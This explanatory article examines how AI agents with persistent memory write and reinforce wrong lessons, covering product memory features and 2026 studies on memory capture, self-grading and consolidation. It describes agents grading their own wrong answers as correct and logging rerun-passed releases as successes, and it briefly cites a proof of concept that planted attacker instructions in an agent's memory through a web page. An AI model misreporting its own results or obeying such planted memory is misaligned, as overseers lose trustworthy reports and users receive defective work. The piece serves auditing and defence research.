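# Detecting Wrong Lessons That Build Up in an AI Agent's Own Memory

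## How an agent learns from its own records, and how a wrong lesson survives

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A coding agent, for instance, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes. Training fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) before the agent starts work, and by default the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. Many developers now add a memory store, which holds text or records that the agent keeps between tasks and can read later. An agent with such a store can behave differently in June than it did in January even though its weights are the same, so testing the model alone won't reveal the change.

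*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) separates memory in the narrow sense, which covers only the earlier steps of one attempt at a task, from information that carries over between attempts. Some of what carries over is plain fact, such as which package manager a project uses. Most of the rest is lessons, which are rules, summaries or procedures that the agent infers from its past work and stores for reuse. A wrong lesson is one that is false, or true only under conditions it leaves out, and that makes some later decisions worse.

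### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to release software updates, and today it has to release a change to a web shop's checkout page. The agent runs the integration tests, which check whether separate parts of the system work together, and one test fails. The agent reruns the test, which passes this time, and releases the change. The raw record of what the agent saw, did and obtained during the task is called an episode.

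The next step is grading, which determines whether the episode succeeded. The grader can be a test, a user, a model or the agent itself. Here it is the test suite, which passed on its latest run, so the agent logs a success. That grade is based only on what anyone could know within minutes of the release.

Next comes consolidation, which usually runs in the background and rewrites episodes and older lessons into new lessons. A model reads several episodes like this one and writes, "integration tests here are unreliable; rerun a failed test and continue if it passes". This is a fair enough summary of the episodes, since tests failed, then passed on a second run, and no one had complained. But a later reader can't tell from it which tests failed, how often, or whether anyone looked into the cause.

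The sentence stays in the memory store until retrieval, when the system selects which stored items the agent will read for its current task. Some systems select items close in meaning to the task, while others load the same file at the start of every session. The next time an integration test fails, the agent reads its lesson, reruns the test, gets a pass and goes ahead with the release. That run becomes a new episode, graded as a success, which the next round of consolidation can use.

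The agent reran the test because of the lesson, and the success that followed now supports the lesson. This is self-reinforcement, in which a lesson shapes behaviour and the records of that behaviour then count as support for the lesson. A toy example from Zhang and colleagues follows the same pattern, though they present it as memory working properly. An agent is choosing a film for a user called Alice, whose watch list holds *Interstellar*, *Planet Terror* and *Candle in the Tomb*. It assumes that Alice never watches horror at night, so it proposes *Interstellar*. She is delighted, but her reaction doesn't show whether she would have enjoyed *Planet Terror*.

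A descendant of a lesson is any episode or later lesson that the agent produces under its influence. If the deployment agent later writes a release checklist with a rerun step and copies the checklist into its notes on a second service, the lesson is entrenched, meaning that other stored items repeat or depend on it, so deleting the original no longer removes its effect. To trace a lesson's descendants, an auditor needs provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and which earlier items influenced it.

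Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that errors accumulate in a store that the agent itself rewrites, whereas an error in ordinary document retrieval affects only a single lookup. One of the risks they list is "procedural drift", the reinforcement of suboptimal workflows, which is very close to the deployment agent's problem. Their framework is conceptual, so it gives a reason to expect the problem but doesn't estimate how common it is. The experiments on how lessons degrade bear on that question.

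### Memory features in current products

Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents the closest match to this loop in *Episodic memory strategy*, which covers a feature of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The feature follows a conversation turn by turn, detects when an episode is complete, and condenses it into one record with the situation, the intent, an assessment of the outcome and a justification. AWS calls this condensing "consolidation", but consolidation as described here is closer to AWS's "reflection", which compares episodes and records which tools and approaches tend to work. Developers can have the agent query both episodes and reflections when a new task begins. One of AWS's sample episodes is a code deployment in which the agent met an error and got past it with a different approach, a description that would also fit a failed test followed by a passing rerun.

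The pipeline also does its own grading. AWS's *Build agents to learn from experiences using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore episodic memory* explains that reflection looks up similar past episodes that count as successful, and that each reflection carries a confidence score from 0.1 to 1.0 for how well it generalises. A release with a hidden defect would enter that comparison as a success. Reflections did improve results in AWS's tests. On simulated retail customer-service tasks, they raised an agent's pass rate from 65.8% to 77.2% by the most lenient of three measures, and on airline tasks from 47% to 58%. But AWS drew the memories from one set of past conversations and then tried them on new queries. It did not feed the results back through the memory for months, which would have given self-reinforcement a chance to work.

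One developer's trial suggests how the confidence score might change. In *AgentCore Episodic Memory*, Arroyo describes building an agent that diagnoses infrastructure faults and loading five past incidents into its memory. The service produced a reflection about exhausted database connections with a confidence of 0.9, and Arroyo writes that the score grew with each incident that confirmed the pattern. In his account, an episode closed when the user reported that the timeouts had gone. If they had come back two weeks later, the episode would already have been recorded as a success. This is one person's report on five incidents, and AWS does not promise in its own description of the score that it rises with each confirmation.

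Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps an "auto memory" by default. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes it as notes that Claude writes for itself about build commands, debugging insights and workflow habits. The notes are plain text files that a person can open and edit. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the main file, whichever comes first, into every session.

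The other feature, "dreaming", is for agents on Anthropic's hosted service, and Anthropic launched it in May as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). It is a very pure form of consolidation. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes an existing memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store from them. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The old store stays as it was, so a reviewer can compare the two and discard the new one, which makes auditing easier. Preferring the latest value can cause errors, though, because a wrong lesson can easily be newer than the correct note it contradicts.

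GitHub's Copilot Memory stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it. According to GitHub's documentation, when Copilot retrieves a fact, it checks those citations against the current branch before using it. The system was in public preview on all paid plans as of May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). In an engineering post, GitHub (2026) describes a stress test in which staff seeded repositories with false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. GitHub reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and stored corrections.

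That is decent evidence for claims that can be checked against the code. For a claim like "Integration tests here are unreliable", though, the citation would lead to an existing test file, and reading it would seldom reveal whether its failures deserve attention. GitHub's headline result from real use is that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. This result has a similar gap because a merge, like a passing rerun, comes before any late defects appear.

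### Why nobody notices the deployment agent's mistake

The deployment agent does 1,000 tasks a month, and its lesson about rerunning tests applies to 100 of them. Before the agent had the lesson, 5% of its releases, or 50 a month, reached users with a defect. On the 100 tasks where it now reruns the tests and continues, the rate is 15%. Those tasks produce 15 defects a month and the other 900 still produce 45, for a total of 60, or 6%. The defect rate has tripled where the lesson applies, but the overall rate has risen by only one percentage point, which could pass for chance variation for some time.

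Rerunning a failed test does harm when the fault is real but intermittent. Suppose two parts of the checkout code occasionally write to the same record at the same moment, so that a test fails in one run out of three. After a first failure, the rerun passes two times out of three, and the agent then releases a fault that it might have found by reading the failure log. Rerunning is the right response to other failures, such as those caused by a slow network. The lesson is wrong because it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

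The agent logs each passing rerun as a success, so its own records show no problem. The defect surfaces weeks later, in a complaint or a bug ticket that nobody links to the lesson. Even someone who made the link would see that 85 of the 100 releases had gone well. Over a year, the agent can log up to 1,200 apparent confirmations of the lesson, while the lesson causes about 120 extra defects. The agent reads about none of these defects when it revises its notes.

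Nor will the lesson fade from disuse, because several of these systems tie retention to use. GitHub deletes an entry after 28 unused days, but the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional feature, set out in OpenAI's *Memories*, that turns past threads into memory files in the background. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memory Internals*, an outside analysis, reports that the consolidating agent sees usage statistics and can preserve often-used memories even when they are old. Lam and colleagues adopt a formula for forgetting in which a stored item's relevance *w* falls with the time Δτ since its last successful retrieval:

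w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here η sets the time scale of the curve and κ sets its shape. An agent that retrieves a lesson 100 times a month uses it about every 0.3 days on average. With η at 30 days and κ at 1 (values chosen only for illustration), relevance after 0.3 days is e^(−0.01), or 0.99, so the lesson stays almost as fresh as on the day the agent wrote it.

Learned workflows may get further protection. AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* gives them the longest retention and the strictest criteria for pruning, though it also advises customers to check that they remain valid as procedures change. These checks matter because frequent use is good evidence that an item is relevant, but not that it is true.

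### Stale facts, planted items and single failures

A fact that has gone out of date was once true. A note on which folder holds the interface code becomes false when someone moves the folder, and anyone can check this by looking. Expiry dates and citation checks work well for such facts. The deployment lesson, however, may never have been true in the form the agent gave it, and a single look at the code can't settle the matter. A lesson can also go out of date, as an undated one would if the tests really were unreliable in spring and the team repaired them in summer. It would still differ from a stale folder name in a way that matters to an auditor, because the agent keeps generating apparent support for the lesson by using it.

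Attackers can also write to an agent's memory. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, built a proof of concept that used a web page to manipulate an agent's session summary, so that the attacker's instructions entered its memory and persisted into later sessions. Because such instructions come from outside, defenders can look for text from untrusted sources or for instructions unrelated to the job. That search would miss the deployment lesson, which the agent wrote itself from real episodes in its ordinary work.

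A failed task may not involve any stored item. Before the lesson existed, 5% of the deployment agent's releases already had defects, so about five of the 15 defects a month that now come from the 100 affected tasks would have happened anyway. You usually can't tell which five from an individual bug ticket. A wrong lesson shows up as a pattern across many tasks, most of which may look like successes. An investigator who takes failures one at a time can fix each defect without opening the memory store.

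### What an audit has to establish

An audit must answer three questions about a suspect lesson: is it wrong, does it change behaviour, and is its influence growing?

Finding out whether the lesson is wrong requires evidence from outside the loop. The agent's success log isn't enough, however long it gets, because the lesson helped produce the entries. For the deployment agent, an auditor could match late bug tickets to the releases that caused them, or run the suspect tests many times on code with known faults and on code without any.

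A false lesson can also be harmless. The agent may never retrieve it, or may retrieve it and do something else. Anthropic notes that Claude treats its memory files as context rather than enforced configuration. A paired run directly tests whether a lesson affects behavior by running the same task with and without it, with all else equal. If the deployment agent reruns failed tests and carries on in both versions, the habit comes from the model, the instructions or some other note, and deleting the lesson will not help. The effect of the whole store can be measured by comparing the agent's score with the no-memory baseline, which is the same model's score on the same tasks with an empty memory store.

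A wrong lesson becomes more urgent to fix as it affects more tasks. At 100 tasks a month, the lesson causes ten extra defects. If later lessons derived from it spread the same habit to 300 tasks, with the same 15% defect rate, the number of extra defects rises to 30 and the overall defect rate reaches 8%, even if the wording of the original lesson never changes. An auditor can count how often the agent retrieves the lesson and how many other items in memory now repeat it. The auditor can also rerun a fixed set of anchor tasks with known answers over time, keeping them out of the agent's memory. Because these tasks stay the same, a change in the company's workload cannot explain a falling score on them.

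## Theory: when repeated experience confirms a false belief

Economists and organisation theorists described errors like the deployment agent's rerun habit decades before language models existed. They asked how shops, firms and people that keep learning from experience can end up permanently wrong.

### Learners that stop collecting evidence

In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. (A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player has to discover.) Each customer gives the shop information only about the price it charged. The shop is fully rational and weighs today's profit against the future value of what it might learn, but there is still some chance that it settles permanently on the less profitable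 price. After enough bad luck with the better price, the shop expects another trial to lose more profit than the information is worth. It stops trying that price, and later sales at the other price can't reveal the mistake.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), by Jerker Denrell and James March, studies less sophisticated learners, which repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option avoids it, so the mistake stays. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

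A hypothetical example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a familiar method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time. A learner keeps trying the new method but drops it for good as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. The chance of this happening is 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of learners would abandon the better method. If the new method worked only 40% of the time, the learner would be certain to drop it eventually.

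Barbara Levitt and James March described a related problem, superstitious learning, in *Organizational Learning* (1988). It occurs when experience feels convincing but the learner has misjudged what caused the outcome. In a boom, almost anything a firm does is followed by success, so the firm becomes attached to whichever routines it happened to have. The deployment agent works in similar conditions. Even where its lesson does harm, 85 releases in 100 go well, so the agent would see many successes with nearly any release habit.

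In all these cases, the learner stops collecting the data that would correct it. The shop no longer posts the other price, and the firm never runs a different routine for comparison. The deployment agent doesn't read the failure log once a rerun has passed, so it has no record of what the log contained. The textbook remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying the option that looks worse.

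An agent with a memory store has a further difficulty because it writes the records it later learns from and sometimes grades them too, whereas Rothschild's shop at least observes its sales correctly. Three preprints from 2026 model this situation, each with a different kind of memory store.

### A store that never deletes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, study the loop with almost everything else removed. They invent a company, Baldrix Holdings, give it a figure of 68.91M, and change one digit to make a false version. The store starts with 10 records, of which either one or nine give the false figure. At each step the software retrieves 8 records at random, asks the model for the figure, and adds its answer to the store as a new record. After 150 steps the store holds 160 records. Nobody checks the answers, the prompt contains no warning about errors,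 and the software never deletes anything. Since the company doesn't exist, the model can't know the answer from training, and the outcome depends on how it reads the records.

The authors summarise a model's reading behaviour in a copy function, γ(φ). This is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records is false. They measure it by counting, at every step, how many of the eight records were false and what the model then answered. Averaging γ over the sets of eight that a random draw could produce gives γ_eff(f), the chance of a false answer when a share f of the whole store is false. The expected drift of that share is then

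df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

where n is the number of records and t counts steps. If the next record is more likely to be false than the average record already in the store, the false share rises. Take a store of 20 records, half of them false, and a model that would answer falsely 70% of the time. The equation puts the expected rise at 0.2/20, or one percentage point per step. With 150 records, the same behaviour moves the share by about an eighth of a point.

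The equation also gives a threshold for whether a rare error spreads. When false records are scarce, a draw of eight contains one with probability of about 8f. If the model copies a lone false record with probability c, it writes a false answer with probability of about 8fc. This exceeds f whenever c is above 1/8, so false records then tend to multiply. Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real capital cities, with another real capital as the false answer, and it predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs.

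The store never deletes records, so the true records it starts with limit how much of it can become false. A store that starts with one true record and ends with 160 records in total can be at most 159/160, or 99.4%, false. Chen and colleagues call a run captured when more than half of its final records are false. Of their first 15 runs that started with nine false records, seven were captured, and four of those ended within two records of the limit. The other eight ended with at most 31% of their records false.

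They then repeated the experiment with 220 new runs. Of these, 173 ended captured, 39 ended at or below that same 31%, and only eight finished in between. The mean false share was 79%, but only 18 of the 220 runs finished within ten points of it. In an audit of many agents, a fleet-wide average could likewise describe almost none of them, so the spread of individual results is more useful.

Two runs of Gemma 3 27B illustrate how this happens. Both began with a memory store that was 90% false, and both retrieved seven false records out of eight at the first step. In one run the model answered correctly anyway, went on to write the truth 148 times in 150, and finished with a store that was 7% false. In the other it wrote the false figure at the first step and never wrote the truth.

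The runs separate partly because the models copy more readily as false records pile up in what they read. When a biased coin that ignored the store replaced the model, up to 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. But copying doesn't fully explain the separation. At 90% false, four of the five models drift towards the truth on average, yet those four still ended captured in 68% to 82% of runs. Luck was also expected to matter less in a larger store, so that starting with eight times as many records would shrink the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but the spread shrank by a factor of only 1.07. Successive answers by the same model are evidently correlated, and nobody has yet modelled how.

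The copy function itself has better support. Simulations that used only this function came within nine percentage points of each model's actual capture rate, provided the function was measured on the same 44 topics they were predicting. When it was measured on just three topics, the predicted capture rate for Gemma was 9%, against an actual 68%. Measuring how readily an agent copies its own errors would therefore require testing it on dozens of topics.

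These five models were fairly small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The authors predicted in advance that capture would fall below 50% in frontier models, but it stayed above that level. The preprint gives two figures for the frontier models, 0.850 in its abstract and 0.786 in a summary figure. The second matches the small models' rate (173/220), so it was probably copied by mistake, and 0.850 is more likely to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older Anthropic model, ended captured in all 20 of its runs. Capture also doesn't require a store that starts out mostly false. In a separate test on one model, half the runs ended captured after starting with a single false record in ten.

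A further experiment used stores with a fixed proportion of false records and asked each question eight times, with a new random draw of records each time. With 90% of records false, four models gave the true answer 13% to 23% of the time on a single try, but the true answer appeared at least once in eight tries for 63% to 75% of the questions. The store still contained the right answer, but the models had become inconsistent about it. Asking the same question several times, with different retrieved records, could therefore expose a problem that a single confident answer would hide. This check would have to happen fairly early, because once only one of a store's 160 records is true, a draw of eight includes it only 5% of the time.

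### Four attempts to fix it

Chen and colleagues tested four interventions. In the first, they added verified true records to the store to see whether the timing mattered. The table shows the share of runs that ended captured, with 15 runs in each cell. Without any verified records, the share was 47%.

| True records added | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
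| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding five true records at the start more than halved the capture rate, but adding forty-five at the end had no measurable benefit. Dilution explains much of this difference. Adding fifteen true records to the original ten cuts the false share from 90% to 36%, and the model reads mostly true records from that point on. If the store has already grown to 145 records, 144 of them false, adding the same fifteen leaves it 90% false.

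The percentages are unreliable because the comparison group was lucky. The same set-up without verified records had a capture rate of 79% in the larger experiment. But the order (early best, late worst) held in a rerun with 220 runs per schedule, which suggests that early audits are better than late ones.

The second intervention was a gate that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority, a popular idea because agreement often indicates truth. The gate helped or did no harm in stores that began mostly true. In stores that began mostly false, it kept admitting the error and rejecting the correction, so every model's store ended up about 99% false. This included models that might have cleaned up their own stores without the gate.

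The third gave the model one extra line holding its own previous answer, while keeping prompt length equal. This appeared to help in mostly true stores, though the result missed the paper's own standard on one of three repetitions. It made no consistent difference in mostly false stores, and it is hard to see why it would, since repeating the agent's last answer adds no new evidence.

Finally, the experimenters labeled records with their source so that the model could discount its own earlier answers. The labels did no harm in mostly true stores, but they reduced neither copying nor capture in mostly false ones. They changed the outcome only when the experimenters made them correlate with truth. An agent's own records are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so knowing that the agent wrote a record isn't enough to tell whether it is true. Source labels can still help an auditor trace where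 an error went.

There is reason to treat these results with caution. Many of the predictions were frozen before data collection, and the paper reports the ones that failed, which is good practice. But the code and the frozen predictions are planned for release only after a journal or conference accepts the paper, so nobody else can check them yet.

### A grader that passes wrong work

In the model above, every answer is stored in the same way. Many agents instead grade each episode and later trust only those that passed. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the grader is the agent itself or a similar model. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct. The figure was 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

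An inflated grade can do damage in two ways. If the system favours items with high scores, it retrieves wrong items more often. Raising their scores by b multiplies their share of retrievals by up to e^(b/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. If the system retrieves by similarity alone, it retrieves wrong items no more often than before, but the agent sees them marked as correct and relies on them more.

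The model of the loop needs only a few quantities. Let p be the share of trusted items that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

e(p) = min(1, e₀ + kp)

where e₀ is its error rate when nothing it trusts is wrong, and k measures how strongly bad memories affect its work. The grader passes a wrong episode with probability l and a correct one with probability s. Among newly trusted items, the wrong share is therefore

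e·l / (e·l + (1 − e)·s)

The store gradually comes to resemble its newest items, so p settles where this expression equals p.

This example uses illustrative values of e₀ = 0.1, k = 0.6, s = 0.9 and l = 1, which means the grader passes every wrong episode. With a clean store, the agent errs 10% of the time, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.81), or 11%, of its newly trusted items are wrong. If 11% of the whole store becomes wrong, the agent errs 16.6% of the time and 18% of the next batch is wrong. The following two batches would be 23% and 26% wrong, and the share settles near 30%, where the agent errs on 28% of its tasks.

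If the grader catches half of the wrong episodes (l = 0.5), the wrong share settles near 9%. Halving the grader's leniency cuts the wrong share by more than two thirds, because each error kept out of the store also prevents some later ones.

Asadolahi and colleagues measured the same quantities on an agent that writes database queries. They ran it on the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark with known answers. The table lists their values next to those from the illustration.

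| Case | e₀ | k | s | l | Wrong share without feedback | Wrong share where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, grader passes all errors | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 11% | 30% |
| Illustration, grader passes half | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 6% | 9% |
| Measured on BIRD | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 28% | 45% |

The real agent made more errors to begin with and depended less on its memory than the illustrative one. The model does not predict total collapse for either agent. A store can stay entirely wrong only if it makes the agent fail every time. That requires e₀ + k to reach 1, and the sum is about 0.7 in all three rows.

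The observed wrong share on BIRD was 42%, close to the predicted 45% and well above the 28% predicted without feedback. The paper treats this as evidence that the loop compounds errors. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the 28% relies on an error rate of 0.32 from questions where the agent happened to retrieve no wrong memories, and those questions may have been easier. The link between bad memories and errors did hold within three difficulty bands, but three bands are coarse. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had been equally lenient with that agent, the formula would give a wrong share of 43% without any feedback. So the BIRD data fit the model but don't establish that feedback filled the store with errors.

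The evidence that wrong memories do harm is better, because it comes from an intervention. A modified version of the agent lowers the stored grade of suspicious episodes, such as those whose query crashed, returned nothing, or filtered on a value that never appeared in the question. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. Accuracy averaged 56.9% over two runs with this correction and 54.0% without it. The agent with no memory scored 52.4%.

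The self-graded store beat the no-memory baseline by 1.6 points even though 42% of its trusted items were wrong. An audit that checked only whether the memory helps overall would have passed the store and missed the further 2.9 points available from fixing it.

### Why a second opinion may not help

A natural response is to have a stronger model regrade the stored memories. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 factual memories from Claude Haiku 4.5, using each checker's verdicts to lower suspect grades. They measured how well the stored grades correlated with the truth.

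The correlation was 0.22 before any correction. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, while averaging the verdicts of three GPT-5.4 models raised it only to 0.27. The smallest of the three, used alone, lowered it to 0.06. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

But the judges tend to misjudge the same answers as the original grader. If b is the error in the agent's own grade, we can write a checker's error as βb + η, where η is the part unrelated to b. When the checker's verdict replaces the old grade, the original bias disappears if β is 0 and fully survives if β is 1, and the checker's own noise η remains in either case. A more capable judge is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and the stronger GPT-5.4 models' mistakes didn't differ enough on this set of memories. This result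 covers only one set of memories and one family of judges, so it doesn't show that model review never works, but it does suggest looking for evidence from outside the models first.

### A store that overwrites

The third model covers stores where new items replace old ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps at most four past attempts for each task, with one slot each for the most efficient success, the first success that followed a failure, a failed attempt that has since proved useful, and the most recent failure. New attempts overwrite old ones in these slots, so the store can't fill up with old errors.

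Their bound treats each slot as either clean or wrong. Suppose that at each update a clean slot turns wrong with probability at most a, and a wrong slot becomes clean with probability at least λ. In the long run, the share of wrong slots is at most

a / (a + λ)

and an error stays, on average, for at most 1/λ updates. With a = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 (again only an illustration), at most 17% of slots are wrong and an error lasts ten updates on average. Those are updates to the slot, so for an agent that revises its notes once a month, ten updates is most of a year.

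This result is more hopeful than the one for a store that never deletes, because overwriting can remove any error. But the bound holds only if the chance of correction never falls below λ, and self-reinforcement could break that condition. If each apparent success makes the agent less likely to replace a lesson, λ may shrink as the lesson ages. At λ = 0.01, the upper bound on the share of wrong lessons rises to 67%, and the average time an error stays in memory rises to 100 updates. Yang and colleagues haven't measured either probability, which they note would require paired runs or something equivalent.

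Many systems score each stored item by the average result of the tasks that used it, so all the items retrieved for a task share the credit, whether or not they contributed. Yang and colleagues give a precise form to the problem that Levitt and March described by defining a "memory-reward trap" as an item that contributes nothing, or does harm, but still has better results than the agent would get without it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks overall, and a useless note is retrieved mainly on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The note will score about 0.95.

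More data won't fix this. The expected squared gap between an item's score and its true contribution is

(v + d)² + σ²/n

where v is the average result without the item, d is the bias from the company the item keeps and the tasks it comes up on, σ² is the variance of the results, and n is the number of uses. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays put. After a hundred easy tasks, the useless note has a score of 0.95 give or take 0.02, which is a very precise measurement of the wrong thing. The deployment agent's 1,200 confirmations a year have the same defect.

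The textbook remedy, trying rarely used options more often, can make the trap worse. Yang and colleagues blanked the useful content of 10% of the items in a memory store, kept their titles so that the agent would still retrieve them, and ran several systems for ten rounds of computer-administration tasks. In a system called MemRL, which scores every past attempt separately, the blank items received an average of 3.7 undeserved positive updates. Adding a bonus for trying rarely used items raised that average to 7.2 and lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 78.4%. The researchers' own four-slot system averaged 2.4 undeserved updates and had a success rate of 82.0%.

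Trying the neglected price in Rothschild's shop yields unbiased information about that price, but trying a neglected item in a memory store with shared credit may only give it credit for another item's success. The difference in success rates is small, and a blank note is much easier to displace than a plausible wrong one, so the experiment is best read as a caution against adding exploration without also working out which item deserves the credit. The researchers also saw MemRL write a new blank operation after reading one, which is a small case of the error reproduction that experiments on running agents examine directly.

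### From simple models to real lessons

Chen and colleagues used synthetic facts, so their models had no prior knowledge to check the records against. On the real capitals, when every retrieved record was false, the models copied the error 71% of the time for the countries they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. A lesson such as "integration tests here are unreliable" is probably more like a fact about the invented company than one about a capital city. The model can't have learned how one firm's test suite behaves from its training data, though it may have learned about flaky tests in general.

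Random retrieval is another big simplification. Most products rank items by relevance, commonly with an embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning). When Chen and colleagues switched to an embedding ranking, the capture rate fell from 53% to 3% in mostly true stores and rose slightly, to 100%, in mostly false ones. The ranking kept returning the same eight records, so the store tended to move toward whichever belief most of those eight supported. This test covered only two models with ten repetitions each, but the effect is large, and the capture rates above don't carry over to an ordinary product. The early luck that decides a random-retrieval run may matter less there, while the few items that always rank first matter more.

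None of the three models includes much consolidation, either. Anthropic's dreaming feature merges duplicate entries, which could reduce fifty copies of an error to one and leave true records less outnumbered. It could equally discard the one record that contradicts the error as stale. The last true record always survives in Chen and colleagues' store, but it may not in a store that rewrites itself.

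The biggest simplification is treating each item as either true or false, when real lessons are usually conditional rules. The deployment agent's lesson holds for slow networks and fails for collisions in the checkout code, so its successes are often genuine. Such a store has no single false share to track, and a grader could be right about every slow network while missing every collision. The formulas still apply if each condition is treated separately, with its own error rate and leniency. For the checkout collisions, l is close to 1 because the grader checks only whether the rerun passes. An auditor who averages over all failed tests would get a much lower value of l.

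## Experiments on how wrong lessons get written

Two papers from 2026 study how agents write lessons that are true only under certain conditions but don't state those conditions, like the deployment agent's lesson. Agents in one paper rewrite their notes hundreds of times, while in the other a single ordinary conversation is often enough to produce such a lesson.

### Lessons made from correct answers

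*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tests consolidation on several sets of agent tasks, including household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and errands across everyday apps (AppWorld). It also uses a stream of puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the agent must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A puzzle combines a rule for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside the frame", with an operation such as recolouring them. There are only six selection rules, so the researchers can tell which puzzles share a rule and whether a lesson describes a rule that exists.

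In one experiment, the consolidating model received the same solved puzzles sorted by selection rule, all together in one pass, or in a stream of small batches, with the lessons rewritten after each batch. The sorted puzzles produced the most useful lessons and the stream produced the least useful, although agents in daily use get a stream. The solutions were identical, so the difference must come from the rewriting.

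The best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The researchers streamed the correct solutions through consolidation and then gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles with the resulting lessons. According to the abstract, it failed on 54% of them. Dylan Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, repeats that failure rate in its summary but further down reports that accuracy fell to 54%. The full paper shows that the second version is correct. GPT-5.4 solved 10 of the 19 in one run and averaged 55.8% over ten runs, so it failed on roughly 46%.

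Even the corrected figure probably overstates the damage, because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They later widened the set to 33, taking every puzzle that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and its average on those was 58.5%. If it could reliably solve all of the original 19, that average would have been at least 79%. Some of the 19 were therefore probably lucky passes, which GPT-5.4 might have missed on a second attempt with or without lessons. On the wider set, which gives a fairer measure, accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. That 20-point loss is still large, given that the lessons were made entirely from right answers.

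### Useful at first, then worse

Lessons usually improved performance at first and then reduced it. In ScienceWorld, the score climbed for about 20 updates and then fell below the no-memory baseline. In the longest ALFWorld run, a small model (GPT-5-nano) rewrote the notes 200 times, and three sizes of another model (Qwen3.5) used them on 48 test chores. The two smaller sizes each completed 15 chores without notes and 35 with the notes from the twentieth rewrite. Someone auditing the notes at that point would have judged them excellent for these two sizes, but the models completed only 15 and 16 chores with the notes from the last rewrite. The largest size did best with the starting notes, which GPT-5.4 had written in one go. It completed 41 chores with those, 22 with the final notes and 19 with none.

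The decline occurred in stronger models too. The researchers also let four of them manage their own notes, free to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The drop from the best score is a slightly unfair measure because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Even an unchanging memory would show some decline. Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their no-memory scores, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points ahead. Ten points is only five puzzles here, so none of these gaps is very reliable on its own.

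How often GPT-5.4 rewrote its lessons made a big difference. When it rewrote them after every puzzle, its average score over ten runs fell from 51.8% at step 100 to 43.2% at step 400. With 32 puzzles per rewrite, it ended at 59.0%, slightly above its step-100 score and about 20 points above its no-memory score of 38.6%, so consolidation can be well worth having. Anthropic's dreaming feature reads up to 100 sessions at once, which is closer to the large batches than the small ones, so the steepest declines may not carry over to it.

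Accuracy changed by less than four points when the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles, so the length of the notes doesn't explain the decline.

### Three kinds of faulty entry

Misgrouping happens when the model merges episodes that don't belong together. GPT-5.4 wrote an entry for puzzles about objects inside a frame, but the entry also has the solver "look for an exterior object with the same shape signature" and mark the centre of the matching object. No puzzle in the set works like this. The model had combined parts of three selection rules, each taken from a correct solution.

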